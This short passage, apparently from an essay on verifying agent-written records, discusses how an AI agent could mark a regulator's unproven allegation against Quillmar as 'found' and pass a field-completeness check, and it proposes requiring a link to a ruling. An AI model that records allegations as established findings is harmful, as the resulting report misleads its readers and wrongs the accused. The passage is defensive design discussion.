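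A tidy record can also make a mistake look reliable. If an agent entered "found" as the status of the regulator's allegation, a program that checks only for empty fields would pass it, and the report would state that a court had found that Quillmar hid tests. Kwon's checker catches some such errors, but only when it recognizes a hedge in the source. A better safeguard would be to require a link to the ruling before the agent can enter "found". The regulator's suit never produced a ruling, so the agent would have nothing to link to.
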